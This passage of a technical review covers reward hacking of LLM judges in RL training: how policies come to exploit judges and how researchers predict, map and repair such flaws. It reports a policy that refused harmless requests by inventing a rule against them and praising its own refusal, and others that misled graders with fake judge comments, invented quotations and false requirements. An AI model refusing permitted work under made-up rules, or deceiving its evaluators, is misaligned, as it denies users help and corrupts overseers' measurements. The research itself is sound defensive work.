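When the judges did not reason, most policies eventually received the top grade of 9 from the judge they were trained against, while the grades from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then dropped sharply. Larger judges delayed the drop and allowed a higher peak, as in the PPO runs of Gao and colleagues, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the drop.

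With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, both the judge's scores and the gold-standard grades rose during training. The gold-standard grades rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. A tester who looked only at these curves would have concluded that reasoning had made the judge safe to train against.

The Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter judge learned to refuse harmless requests, invent a rule that forbade them, and add a favourable assessment of its own refusal. Liu and colleagues read about a hundred of its answers and found this pattern in all of them.

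A shorter run would not have shown this jump, which came after the policy had written more than 700,000 answers, at least 1,024 per step. A full run with a reasoning judge used 64 Nvidia A100 GPUs for about 120 hours, or 7,680 GPU-hours. Wang's entire study used about 67 GPU-hours. A small test therefore gives little assurance about what a thousand steps at this scale would produce.

### A gold standard with the same flaw

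gpt-oss-120b gave these refusals high grades although its instructions told it to treat answers written to win a high score as very poor. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target this particular trick, and the model still failed to detect it.

The trick also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. On 250 creative-writing prompts, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. On 500 harder prompts, which include programming and mathematics, it scored 39.1%. Another Llama policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compares two answers instead of grading one, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts. It too had learned to manipulate the judge, partly by misleading GPT-4.1 into grading against requirements that the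 user had not set and that only the policy's answer met.

The policies' deceptive answers fooled the gold-standard judge, gpt-oss-120b, only when the judge used in training had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges with GRPO alone, rewarding them for matching gpt-oss-120b's grades without showing them its reasoning. Policies trained against these judges fooled them but not gpt-oss-120b, so the gold-standard scores fell as usual.

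There are two plausible explanations. The judges may have inherited the large model's blind spots by imitating its reasoning, so that any trick that fooled them also fooled the large model. Or the imitation may simply have made them better judges, so that the only tricks that still worked on them were ones that fool strong models too. The success against GPT-4.1 favours the second explanation, since no judge had imitated GPT-4.1. But both large models come from OpenAI, so they may share weaknesses.

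A model that helped train the judge is a poor gold standard for testing it, and even models from other developers may not be enough. Zhou combined judges from three families, Qwen, Llama and Gemma, into a strict ensemble, which still accepted 55% of the wrong answers that the self-trained policy had learned to produce. Reading a few answers from late in training would have exposed the problem with the Llama policy, because it was refusing requests for essays.

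### A weaker judge, with and without an opponent

Kenton and colleagues avoided this problem by using competition mathematics, where an answer key served as the gold standard. Their judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon overtook the judge, simulating a future where an older model supervises the training of a stronger one. The judge saw the written solution but not the policy's hidden reasoning. It gave eight separate verdicts on each solution, and the reward was the share that were favourable.

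When the judge was the only source of reward, the reward kept rising after accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6%. The Matthews correlation between the judge's verdicts and the answer key declined steadily. By 30% of the way through training, about nine in ten solutions contained comments written as if they came from the judge or an opponent. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 over the run and became more superficial.

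In the debate version, the policy also plays the critic, whose reward is 1 − r when the solver's is r. Accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. Training against the judge without debate reached 72.6%, and training on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the accuracy lost by relying on the judge.

Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%. They acknowledge this is overconfident, because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent. The calculation also uses only three runs without a critic and four with one.

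The more important claim is that debate keeps accuracy from falling after the peak, since a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training. However, the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so at any given step the solver had received much less training than in the runs without a critic. Tricks that had spread by 30% of the way through the runs without a critic might, at a quarter of the speed, appear only after the debate runs had ended. On the other hand, accuracy in the debate runs levelled off about 40% of the way through and stayed there, whereas accuracy in the runs without a critic began to fall soon after its peak. A run without a critic at the lower learning rate would help to show whether debate or slower training prevented the fall.

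The critic probably has to be trained along with the solver. In preliminary runs, a frozen critic was no better than no critic, and sometimes worse. Two simpler remedies also failed. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster exploitation. Forcing the solver to write short numbered steps lowered the peak and made the later decline steeper.

### Weakening the judge, and a critic that exploits it

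To see how the judge's ability affects exploitation, Kenton and colleagues turned off its hidden reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the policy exploited this weakened judge faster. A critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the solver reply to the critic slowed it further. With that extra round, accuracy was nearly as high as with the normal judge and a single critique. The extra round made no difference for the normal judge.

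The weakened judge's Matthews correlation started lower, but with the extra round it fell at about the same rate as the normal judge's did with one critique. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this rate may matter more than the starting level, which is what a test of the judge before training measures.

The critic is also a policy trained against the judge, and it exploited the judge too. Without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and won arguments, but Kenton and colleagues report in a blog post about the study that accuracy collapsed in those runs. One likely reason is that a critic that wins on nearly every prompt leaves correct and incorrect solutions with almost the same low reward, so the solver has little to learn from.

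The main runs therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. Even within these limits, the critic used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw. Against the weakened judge, it often invented quotations from the solution. The limits kept the solver's training stable but also prevented the critic from explaining subtle errors at length. Kenton and colleagues conclude that players in debate training will probably exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them.

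### A judge that training did not exploit

In the blog post, Kenton and colleagues go further and hypothesise that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward will find and exploit its flaws unless something else in the process prevents it. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) provides a possible counterexample. Its judge's scores are meant to match the probability that an answer is correct. A 1.7-billion-parameter policy trained on these scores in groups of eight answers. Over the 25,600 answers in each run, the average reward never exceeded the share of answers that were correct. The answers grew longer, but the reward did not rise with their length.

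Something other than calibration may have protected the judge. An ordinary judge built on the same base model also gave average rewards below the policy's true accuracy, by 9 to 13 percentage points. A judge can also give some wrong answers high scores while its average stays below the true accuracy, if it underrates enough correct ones.

The run of 25,600 answers was long enough to make the result meaningful, because most judges in Wang's experiments had begun to fail within about 3,000. But it was far shorter than the 700,000 answers that came before the jump in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The result shows that exploitation is not inevitable in a short run, but it does not refute a hypothesis about strong optimisation.

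### Twelve pairs of policy and judge

Wang compared many judges under the same training setup, training two Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, against judges from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. There were 12 policy-judge pairs, with two to four runs each. Every run used 64 answers per step for 150 to 250 steps, with no KL penalty. The judges answered without reasoning first.

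Averaged over runs, no policy-judge pair gained more than four percentage points in accuracy on new problems at any point in training, about the size of the measurement error. Accuracy stayed flat against strong judges and fell sharply against weak ones. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy trained against a 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge went from 33% correct to 2%, while the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 62% to 100%. Zhou's self-trained policy showed a similar pattern on the same problems, with acceptance rising from 72% to 94%.

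Kenton and colleagues instead saw a rise and then a fall, probably because their policy had more room to improve. Training on the answer key raised its accuracy by more than ten percentage points, compared with about five for Wang's larger policy. When a policy has little room to improve, exploiting the judge's errors is the easiest remaining way to get reward, and the gold-standard curve may never rise.

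Wang used the AUC to measure how well a judge separates correct answers from wrong ones before training. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a judge that guesses has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect judge has an AUC of 1. The table shows the results for the smaller policy, with the final fooled fraction averaged over steps 101 to 150.

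| Judge | AUC before training | Steps to a fooled fraction of 0.3 | Final fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 0.76 | 13 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.74 | 14 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.84 | 17 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.76 | 19 | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 0.83 | 17 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.89 | 49 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.84 | 23 | 0.67 |

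Over all 12 pairs, the rank correlation between AUC and the final fooled fraction was −0.69, so judges that discriminated better tended to be fooled less often. The 95% interval, −0.94 to −0.14, is consistent with anything from a weak relation to an almost perfect one.

Within each family, the larger judge held up better, but size was a poor guide across families, as the three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters show. AUC was also an imprecise guide. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge had almost the same AUC, but the Qwen judge ended at 0.82 and the Llama judge at 0.67.

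### The judge's ability or its gap to the policy

A tester with a small budget needs to know whether results from a small policy also apply to a large one. They may if the judge's own ability determines how fast and how far the policy exploits it. But if exploitation depends on how much more capable the judge is than the policy, testing with a small policy will make the judge look safer than it is.

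Kenton and colleagues favour the gap account, writing that exploitation gets worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy. But their experiment with the weakened judge can't show this, because weakening a judge lowers both its absolute ability and its ability relative to the policy. Liu and colleagues' comparison of larger and smaller judges has the same problem.

Wang tried to separate the two accounts by varying both the judge and the policy. The capability gap is defined as

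gap = logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy),

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). For the 0.5-billion-parameter policy and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, it is logit(0.844) − logit(0.33) = 1.69 + 0.71 = 2.40. For the 1.5-billion-parameter policy and the 7-billion-parameter judge, it is 1.49. The gap account therefore predicts that the 3-billion-parameter judge, which is further ahead of its policy, will last at least as long.

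The smaller judge failed sooner. Its fooled fraction reached the 0.3 threshold after about 17 steps, compared with 45 for the larger judge, and ended at 0.82, compared with 0.41. Wang had chosen this comparison before running the 3-billion-parameter judge, along with a second one that gave the same result. The small policy with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge had a gap of 1.76 and reached the threshold after 14 steps, while the larger policy with the 3-billion-parameter judge had a gap of 0.99 and took about 23.

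Both comparisons contradict the gap account, but they don't establish that the judge's ability alone is decisive, because the policy changes along with the judge. The four judges that both policies were trained against allow a more direct check. The larger policy solved more problems, and each judge was worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, so under both accounts it should exploit a judge more. It did not clearly do so. Against three of the judges, the final fooled fractions for the two policies were within 0.04 of each other, and against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge the larger policy's was lower, at 0.65 compared with 0.82. Perhaps a policy that can solve more problems gets more of its reward from correct answers and has less to gain from the judge's errors.

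The 12 pairs cannot statistically separate the accounts. The final fooled fraction had a correlation of −0.30 with the gap and −0.69 with AUC, but the interval for the difference reaches zero. The number of steps to a fooled fraction of 0.3 had a correlation of 0.15 with the gap and 0.51 with AUC, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Adding more judges would be of limited help because, for a fixed policy, the gap equals the logit of the AUC minus a constant, so both measures rank the judges in the same order. Only differences between policies can separate the measures, and there were two policies. The intervals are also too narrow, because the calculation treats the pairs as independent even though they share judges and policies.

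In one of the 12 pairs, a Qwen3 judge with 0.6 billion parameters was smaller than its policy, which had 1.5 billion. The fooled fraction reached 0.3 after 18 steps and ended at 0.98. With a judge as large as the policy, it reached 0.3 after 17 steps and ended at 0.97. These results show no sign of a gap effect, but the larger judge's final fraction was so close to the maximum that the smaller judge could hardly do worse. The smaller judge also solved nearly as many problems as the policy, so its disadvantage was slight.

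Other work mostly agrees that the judge matters more than the policy. Wang notes that Gao and colleagues found about as much over-optimisation with a 6-billion-parameter policy as with a 1.2-billion-parameter one. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) varies the sizes of both judge and policy, and Wang says its 2025 version found that the judge's size mattered most. But earlier research on badly specified rewards found that more capable agents can exploit them more, sometimes suddenly once they pass a certain level of capability. Results from two small policies can't rule out such a threshold.

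The evidence favours the judge's ability when the judge is at least as capable as the policy. It is weak evidence about judges much less capable than the policy, which is the case that worries Kenton and colleagues. A developer who plans to train a strong model against a weak judge should do at least one run with a policy of the intended strength after stress-testing the judge with a small one.

### Can a score before training predict the outcome?

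In Liu and colleagues' experiment, tests before training gave almost no warning of what would happen. The tests measured each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b using Krippendorff's alpha, scaled here so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement before training | Gold-standard score in long training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
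| 14 billion, no reasoning, with grading criteria from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8 billion, reasoning, trained on grades only | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4 billion, reasoning, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8 billion, reasoning, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose |

High agreement did not identify a judge that was safe to train against. Policies exploited the judge with the highest agreement in the usual way. The two reasoning judges had nearly equal agreement, at 86.0 and 85.9, but the gold-standard score fell for policies trained against one and rose for policies trained against the other. The policies whose score rose had learned to deceive the gold standard too.

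*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* also finds that a judge's accuracy on fixed answers can be a poor guide to how well it works in training. It trained policies on creative writing with online DPO, in which the policy keeps generating new answers to compare. Judges that reason were more accurate on fixed answers than judges that don't, at every size, but they often did worse once training began. This appears to contradict the advantage that Liu and colleagues found for reasoning judges. The results may differ because the judges were trained differently. The paper describes its reasoning judges as trained with GRPO, and Liu and colleagues saw ordinary exploitation when they trained their reasoning judges with GRPO alone, without giving them reasoning to imitate.

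Malik and colleagues found similar evidence using PPO itself. They compared eight strong reward models from the same family as the policy. The reward models' benchmark scores ranged from 55.5 to 68.5, but the policies trained on them scored between 59.5 and 60.7 on later tests. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best policy, though the policies' scores were so close that their order may be due to chance.

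Wang's correlation of −0.69 seems more encouraging, but Wang's judges differed much more in quality, with AUCs from 0.68 to 0.89. A score measured before training could screen out poor judges even if it couldn't rank good ones. The judges were also ordinary chat models with no further training, and Wang limits the finding to such judges because other researchers found that more accurate mathematics checkers could still be exploited, especially after fine-tuning.

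Wang then looked for a better predictor than AUC by comparing eight candidates, all measurable before training, on the first eight pairs. The best was the calibration slope, which describes how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with the judge's raw score. Its correlation with the final fooled fraction had an absolute value of 0.95, compared with 0.76 for AUC. To test it blind, Wang fixed the choice of predictor and the prediction formulas, then trained the smaller policy against three new judges, with four runs each, and analysed the results only after everything was locked.

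On the new judges, AUC did better than the slope. It ranked all three correctly, and its predictions of the final fooled fraction were off by 0.095 on average. The slope got two of the three comparisons between judges right, and its predictions were off by 0.188. The slope mostly reflects how widely a model spreads its raw scores, which differs between model families for reasons unrelated to robustness. Picking the best of eight candidates on eight pairs also favours whichever one happened to fit those pairs.

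However, the test doesn't show that AUC is a good predictor, because a random guess would put three judges in the right order one time in six. The study has one human author, who directed an AI system, Claude Opus 5.5, that ran the computations and drafted the paper. The specifications fixed before each stage and the published list of deviations make the work easier to check, but nobody else has repeated it yet.

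Validating a predictor properly would require many more judges, whereas testing one judge directly takes little compute at this scale. Four 200-step runs with the smaller policy used 2.5 to 4.4 A100-hours per judge.

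## Which flaws a run finds, and how runs add up to a map

Wang's fooled fraction measures how many wrong answers a judge comes to accept. To repair the judge, a developer also has to know what those answers look like. A judge can have a dozen flaws, but a training run usually ends up exploiting one or two of them. Lyu and colleagues found that a tester can often predict which flaw a run will exploit first by measuring two rates before training, which takes little compute.

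### Exposure

Training reinforces a faulty pattern only when the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. A pattern's exposure, the starting policy's production rate times the judge's acceptance rate, becomes a count when multiplied by the number of answers per step:

rewarded faulty answers per step = answers per step × production rate × acceptance rate.

Lyu and colleagues state exposure as this count, with 256 answers per step.

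Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per step, 2% of them contain one faulty pattern, and the judge accepts that pattern 61% of the time. Training then rewards the pattern an average of 256 × 0.02 × 0.61 = 3.1 times per step. If a second pattern appears in 1% of answers and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, training rewards it 2.3 times per step. The first pattern therefore gets a head start, although a tester who examined only the judge would have expected the second to get it, because the judge accepts the second more often.

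The example follows two actual runs, in which the planned production rates were 2% for the first pattern and 1% for the second. The measured rates were about 2.1% and 0.4 to 0.6%, respectively, and both runs exploited the first pattern first.

### An experiment with planted patterns

Lyu and colleagues worked with 14 patterns that earlier research had shown to fool judges, including random characters, bare claims that the answer is correct, and text written to look like an instruction to the grader. Among 174,760 answers from the policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, only 19 showed any of these patterns. Even a judge that accepted every such answer would have rewarded fewer than ten of them in a run of 300 steps.

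The researchers therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of them with each pattern. They made three versions of the policy and planted each pattern at a different rate in each version. This changed how often the policy produced a pattern but not how often a judge accepted it, so the design can separate the effects of the two. Before training, they measured acceptance on 471 problems and production on 4,000 answers, about 5% of what one run generates.

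They then ran GRPO 36 times against seven judges, with the judge's verdict as the only reward. The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 runs, all on the harder of two problem sets. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest acceptance rate in only six of these runs, the highest production rate in two, and neither in five.

Six further runs tested the product more directly. Each policy had only two planted patterns, making up 3 to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. The researchers chose each pair so that one pattern had higher exposure while the other had either higher acceptance or higher production. Exposure correctly predicted the result in all six runs.

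Exposure also explains why training exploited the more accurate judge more often in the earlier comparison of two judges. That judge accepted two of the patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, compared with 13% and 37% for the other judge. The accuracy test used ordinary answers, which hardly ever contain such patterns.

The 12 out of 12 result is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because those runs started from only three policies. If we count each starting policy once and include the six extra runs, exposure was right for all nine policies, production alone for four and acceptance alone for two. Acceptance alone did much better at the looser task of telling patterns that training would exploit from those it wouldn't, with an AUC of 0.937 against 0.974 for exposure. A tester who can't measure production rates can still use acceptance rates to list suspect patterns, but not to rank them.

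The experiment covers one small policy, mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and patterns that a simple program can recognise. In the main runs, about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples were planted. Real flaws can be much harder to count. For example, Wang printed a fluent solution with one wrong addition. It has no surface feature that a program could search for, so it is hard to measure in advance how often a policy produces such solutions. Testers can use exposure to rank only the flaws they have already listed, but a training run can reveal new ones.

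The ranking should carry over to PPO, because PPO also samples from the current policy. The number of steps may differ, since GRPO gives rare successes extra weight.

### How exposure sets the onset

If a pattern needs a roughly fixed number of rewards before it spreads, doubling its exposure should halve the time to onset. The runs came close to this rule. Lyu and colleagues fitted

log(onset step) = 5.64 − 1.03 × log(exposure),

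which is nearly the same as dividing 280 by the exposure. The two patterns in the example, with exposures of 3.1 and 2.3, would reach onset at about steps 87 and 119. The prediction is rough, since the 90% window runs from about half to nearly twice the predicted step.

The number of rewards before onset varied from 234 to 804. Winning patterns accumulated rewards faster than expected from their initial exposure, because each reward made the pattern more common. This feedback was stronger in the six runs with two planted patterns, where onset came at 62 to 73% of the predicted step.

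*SimHack* (2026) also tries to predict exploitation before training, but it cautions against relying too much on the starting policy. It defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploit the reward. A higher initial rate of exploitation did not always lead to an earlier onset, and the same starting policy reached onset at very different times under different training recipes. These findings are compatible with the results on exposure, which come from a single recipe, but a tester who changes the learning rate or batch size has to estimate the figure of 280 again.

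### How a second flaw takes over

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts the first flaw a run finds but is of little use for predicting later ones. In four of the runs with two planted patterns, the pattern exploited first had the lower acceptance rate. In three of those four, the pattern with the higher rate reached onset 10, 20 or 130 steps later and had replaced the first by step 300.

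This happens because GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group. At the start, the judge accepts about 21% of all answers, so patterns with acceptance rates of 61% and 90% both do better than average, and the 61% pattern spreads first because it is more common. Suppose it then fills seven of the eight places in a group, and the 90% pattern fills the last. The expected average reward is (7 × 0.61 + 0.90) / 8, or about 0.65. The 61% pattern is now slightly below average and the 90% pattern is well above it, so training shifts towards the 90% pattern.

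A better-accepted pattern can take over only if the policy still produces it. In the fourth run, the policy had stopped producing it by then, and the first pattern stayed dominant. PPO should allow takeovers too, because its value model learns to predict the dominant pattern's usual score, and only answers that score higher then get a positive advantage.

### Subtler biases in a judge that grades against criteria

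The planted mathematics patterns are crude, and a developer might catch them by reading a few answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted subtler flaws in a judge that grades open-ended answers against a list of criteria. The judge was a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters. A second judge added a bonus of 0.5 to any answer in which it found one harmless-seeming feature, such as self-praise or a particular format. They used the grade without the bonus as the gold standard, so their setup could not reveal any other bias in the judge.

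They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on two kinds of task, with four biases for each. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. The table compares each policy's score on a benchmark for its task with the score of a policy trained without the bonus.

| Task | Feature with a bonus | Odds ratio | Onset step | Points lost on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 6.0 |
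| Following instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 6.0 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 9.6 |
| Health questions | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 4.2 |
| Health questions | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 3.0 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 11.3 |

The odds ratio compares good and bad answers from the first 60 steps. A ratio of 0.53 means that the odds of self-praise were about half as high in good answers as in bad ones. The features with low ratios took longest to spread. Wang and colleagues suggest that training for quality also makes whatever tends to appear in good answers more common, and whatever appears in bad ones less common. The ratio therefore indicates whether the policy will produce a flaw more or less often before the bonus takes effect. With only six runs, this explanation is tentative. Some features may instead have been rarer from the start, which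 is how the researchers explain the two runs without exploitation.

Self-praise appeared last and did the most damage on both tasks. A run of 300 steps would have missed it, and ranking flaws by onset alone would have put the most harmful one at the bottom.

Flaws also spread at different speeds after onset. The format bonus required a strict structure, which the policy produced only 66% of the time when prompted for it, compared with at least 95% for the other features. The share of answers with the right format took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. Prompting the policy to produce a suspected pattern is therefore a quick way to estimate how fast that pattern could spread.

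### Continuing after the first flaw

Once one pattern takes over, the policy rarely starts exploiting another. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, the 12 main runs with exploitation had only 14 onsets of exploitation in total. In the 24 runs against the four judges they studied most closely, the policies exploited four of the 14 patterns, although some of these judges accepted others as well. A single run therefore reveals the first flaw the policy exploits and occasionally a second. Finding more requires further runs under different conditions.

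**Blocking a pattern and rerunning.** A rule can reject every answer that shows a known pattern and leave all other verdicts to the judge. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs this way, recording their predictions first. In two, they blocked the pattern with the highest acceptance rate. The original runs had exploited a different pattern, so training exploited that one again. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the original run had exploited. In one of these, training switched to the pattern ranked second by exposure, as predicted. In the other, the predicted pattern did not become more common, and training exploited the one ranked third by exposure. The judge accepted the predicted pattern on 30% of problems, but it accepted 26% of the policy's answers overall, so using the pattern gave the policy almost no advantage.

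Exposure exaggerates the risk of patterns that the judge accepts barely more often than an average answer. A tester can correct for that failure by subtracting the average acceptance rate before multiplying. The corrected score still ranked every winner first in the main runs and the two-pattern runs.

Each further run takes longer, because the flaws that remain have lower exposure. The fitted formula predicts that a pattern with an exposure of 1 needs about 280 steps and one with 0.5 about 575, but no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 reached onset in the main runs. A blocking rule that is too broad rejects good answers, and the run no longer tests the same judge, while a rule that is too narrow lets the policy find a variant of the old pattern that looks like a new discovery.

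**Changing the starting policy** changes which flaws a run finds first, because another base model has different habits. A tester who suspects a particular flaw can also plant the pattern that exploits it in the policy's fine-tuning data. This takes few texts, since two per cent of 2,000 examples is only 40. The run then shows what happens if a policy writes the pattern that often, which is useful to a developer whose training data might contain it. It doesn't show how often an ordinary policy would write the pattern.

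A run produces thousands of wrong answers that the judge accepted, and many are variants of one trick. The useful way to group them is by what the judge would have to detect to reject them. Comparing early answers with late ones helps. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that does this with training logs, without access to the gold standard. It placed the onset of the failure within 16 steps of the reference in five of six runs and was 82 steps late in the sixth. Simpler monitors that examined each answer in isolation missed three of the six, since one answer with a little self-praise looks unremarkable.

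### The map

The results of many runs fit into a table with one row per failure type. In the illustrative row below, the first two rates come from the example above, and the other entries are invented.

| Failure type | Production rate | Acceptance rate | Onset | Loss in true quality | Transfer to other judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims the answer is correct without working it out | 2% | 61% | Step 90 | 14 points of accuracy between the peak and step 300 | Judge B accepts 48%, judge C accepts 3% |

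The production rate comes from sampling the starting policy. With 4,000 answers, an estimate of 2% has a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. A pattern that never appears in the sample probably has a rate below 0.075%, which limits its exposure to 0.19 even if the judge always accepts it.

Testers should measure the judge's acceptance rate on the exact text the policy writes. Lyu and colleagues found that the judge's acceptance rate for one particular wording could differ by up to 67 percentage points from its average for that type of failure. A tester who groups failures too loosely would report an average that doesn't match the rate for any of them.

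Recording a flaw's onset requires a threshold fixed in advance and a note of the training recipe. An entry from a run with planted patterns needs a label saying so. The loss in true quality is either the drop in the gold-standard score from its peak or the gap to a policy trained on the gold standard. If the policy exploited one flaw and then another, both contributed to the loss, and only a run with one of them blocked can separate their contributions.

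Filling in the last column takes no training, because other judges can score the saved answers. A developer can use this column to see whether a second judge would catch what the first one misses. Each entry should give the acceptance rate or the size of the score increase, since a count of successful transfers alone can mislead.

Sorting the rows by exposure shows which flaw a policy is likely to find first. The self-praise runs suggest that the loss column matters at least as much for deciding what to repair.

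### Adding rows without training

Some rows of the map can come from methods that need no policy training. Several have been tried on process reward models, judges that score each step of a solution instead of the whole. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) made fixed edits to 4,687 mathematical solutions without changing the final answer. The edits inserted redundant steps, reordered steps or added words that express confidence. Inserting steps raised one judge's score by more than a tenth on 48% of solutions. Another judge was most sensitive to order, and reordering lowered the correlation of its scores with correctness from 0.38 to about 0.23. The five judges had different main weaknesses, so each judge needs its own map.

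*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) compared three levels of pressure on a judge. The lowest was a set of fixed edits. The next was a search that used the judge's gradients to find text that raises the score of a wrong solution. The highest was using GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the judge's score, with problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition.

The middle level, the token search, would have misled a tester. Against a small Skywork judge, 100 optimised tokens raised the average score of wrong solutions from 0.24 to 0.95, while the search failed completely against a larger Qwen judge. But when each judge served as the reward in training, the Qwen judge failed faster. Its score reached the maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps while the policy's accuracy fell to zero. With the Skywork judge, the score climbed above 0.8 and accuracy never exceeded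 4%.

This is probably because the Qwen judge gives a solution the score of its worst step, and the gradient search could only add text to a solution that already contained a bad step, whereas the policy could leave the steps out. The policy learned to write a single introductory sentence with no mathematics in it, which gave the judge nothing to mark as wrong. The problems were also far too hard for such a small policy to realistically earn reward by solving them. Easier problems might have led to a slower decline.

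Tiwari and colleagues also devised a simple test for describing a failure found by a run. They reworded the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics and had the Skywork judge score them again. The average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47, compared with 0.25 before training. Rewording therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gained in training, or 43%. The other 57% did not depend on the exact wording, but accuracy was so low that little of it can have come from better mathematics.

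### What a nearly full map can guarantee

In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) worked out how far a map with many rows supports the conclusion that few flaws remain. They divided possible edits into a grid of 25 cells, with five types of edit at five sizes. For each cell, the search kept the edit that raised the judge's score most while turning a correct solution into a wrong one.

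A cell of the map can be covered in three senses. It is visited once the search has tried an edit there, exploited once an edit there has fooled the judge, and repaired only when there is an upper limit on how badly the judge can still fail there. Training the judge on one example from the cell does not establish that limit.

Suppose a share ρ of the cells is repaired to a remaining error of at most ε, and the worst error in the other cells is U. Then the average error over all cells is at most

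ρ·ε + (1 − ρ)·U,

provided the repair hasn't made other cells worse. The share of cells with an error above ε is at most 1 − ρ. But ρ says nothing about the size of U, because the one cell nobody has examined may be the worst of all. In a simulated grid of 576 cells with known errors between 0 and 1, repairing 96% of the cells left a worst error of 0.62. The average was at most 0.96 × 0.017 + 0.04 × 0.62, or about 0.04.

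The average of 0.04 is reassuring only if edits are picked at random, because a policy in training moves towards the cell with 0.62 if it ever writes that kind of answer. To put an upper limit on the judge's error, a tester would have to know how far any possible failure lies from an example already checked, and how quickly the error can change over that distance. Nobody has a reliable measure of either for free text.

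On actual judges, the search found 44 successful edits when a solution's score was the average of its steps and only one when it was the lowest step. Nearly all the successful edits padded the solution. If k steps have an average score of r, adding m steps with an average of u changes the overall average by

m / (k + m) × (u − r).

Changing how a judge combines its step scores can replace one flaw on the map with another. If the judge averages them, adding four steps scored at 0.9 to four scored at 0.6 raises the average by 0.15, even if the new steps have no content. Adding steps can't raise the minimum. But the Qwen judge that Tiwari and colleagues trained against used the minimum, and the policy beat it by writing almost nothing.

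The archive also shows why counting transfers can mislead. Every edit that fooled the Qwen judge also raised a second judge's score, and 93% of the edits that fooled the second judge worked on the Qwen judge. Recording only success or failure would therefore make the two judges look equally vulnerable, but the largest increase was 0.005 on the second judge and 0.294 on the Qwen judge.

No policy wrote these edits, so their rows have no production rate. Even an edit that fools the judge every time has zero exposure if the policy never writes anything like it.

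### Repair and retest

The most direct repair is to train the judge on its own failures, as Bukharin and colleagues did with the adversarial answers from Adv-RM. Shihab and Afrin tested this on the Qwen judge by running a new search before and after the repair, on problems the judge had not seen during it. The search found successful edits for 8 of 54 problems before the repair and for 2 to 4 afterwards. The largest score increase fell proportionally less, from 0.33 to about 0.2. Failures found by random search worked at least as well for the repair as those from the archive, so an organised map helps keep track of flaws but is not a better source of training data.

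Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, left the judge unchanged and trained a detector to work beside it. Unlike most studies of 2026, theirs used PPO. In the first stage, a policy called the Hacker trains against a frozen reward model while a small network, the Auditor, learns to recognise its exploits. The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations, and its output A is the estimated probability that a high-scoring answer is genuine. The Hacker's reward is

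J + 0.5 × log A,

where J is the reward model's score. An answer that the Auditor considers 90% likely to be genuine loses only 0.05, and one at 10% loses 1.15, so the Hacker has to find exploits that the Auditor does not yet recognise.

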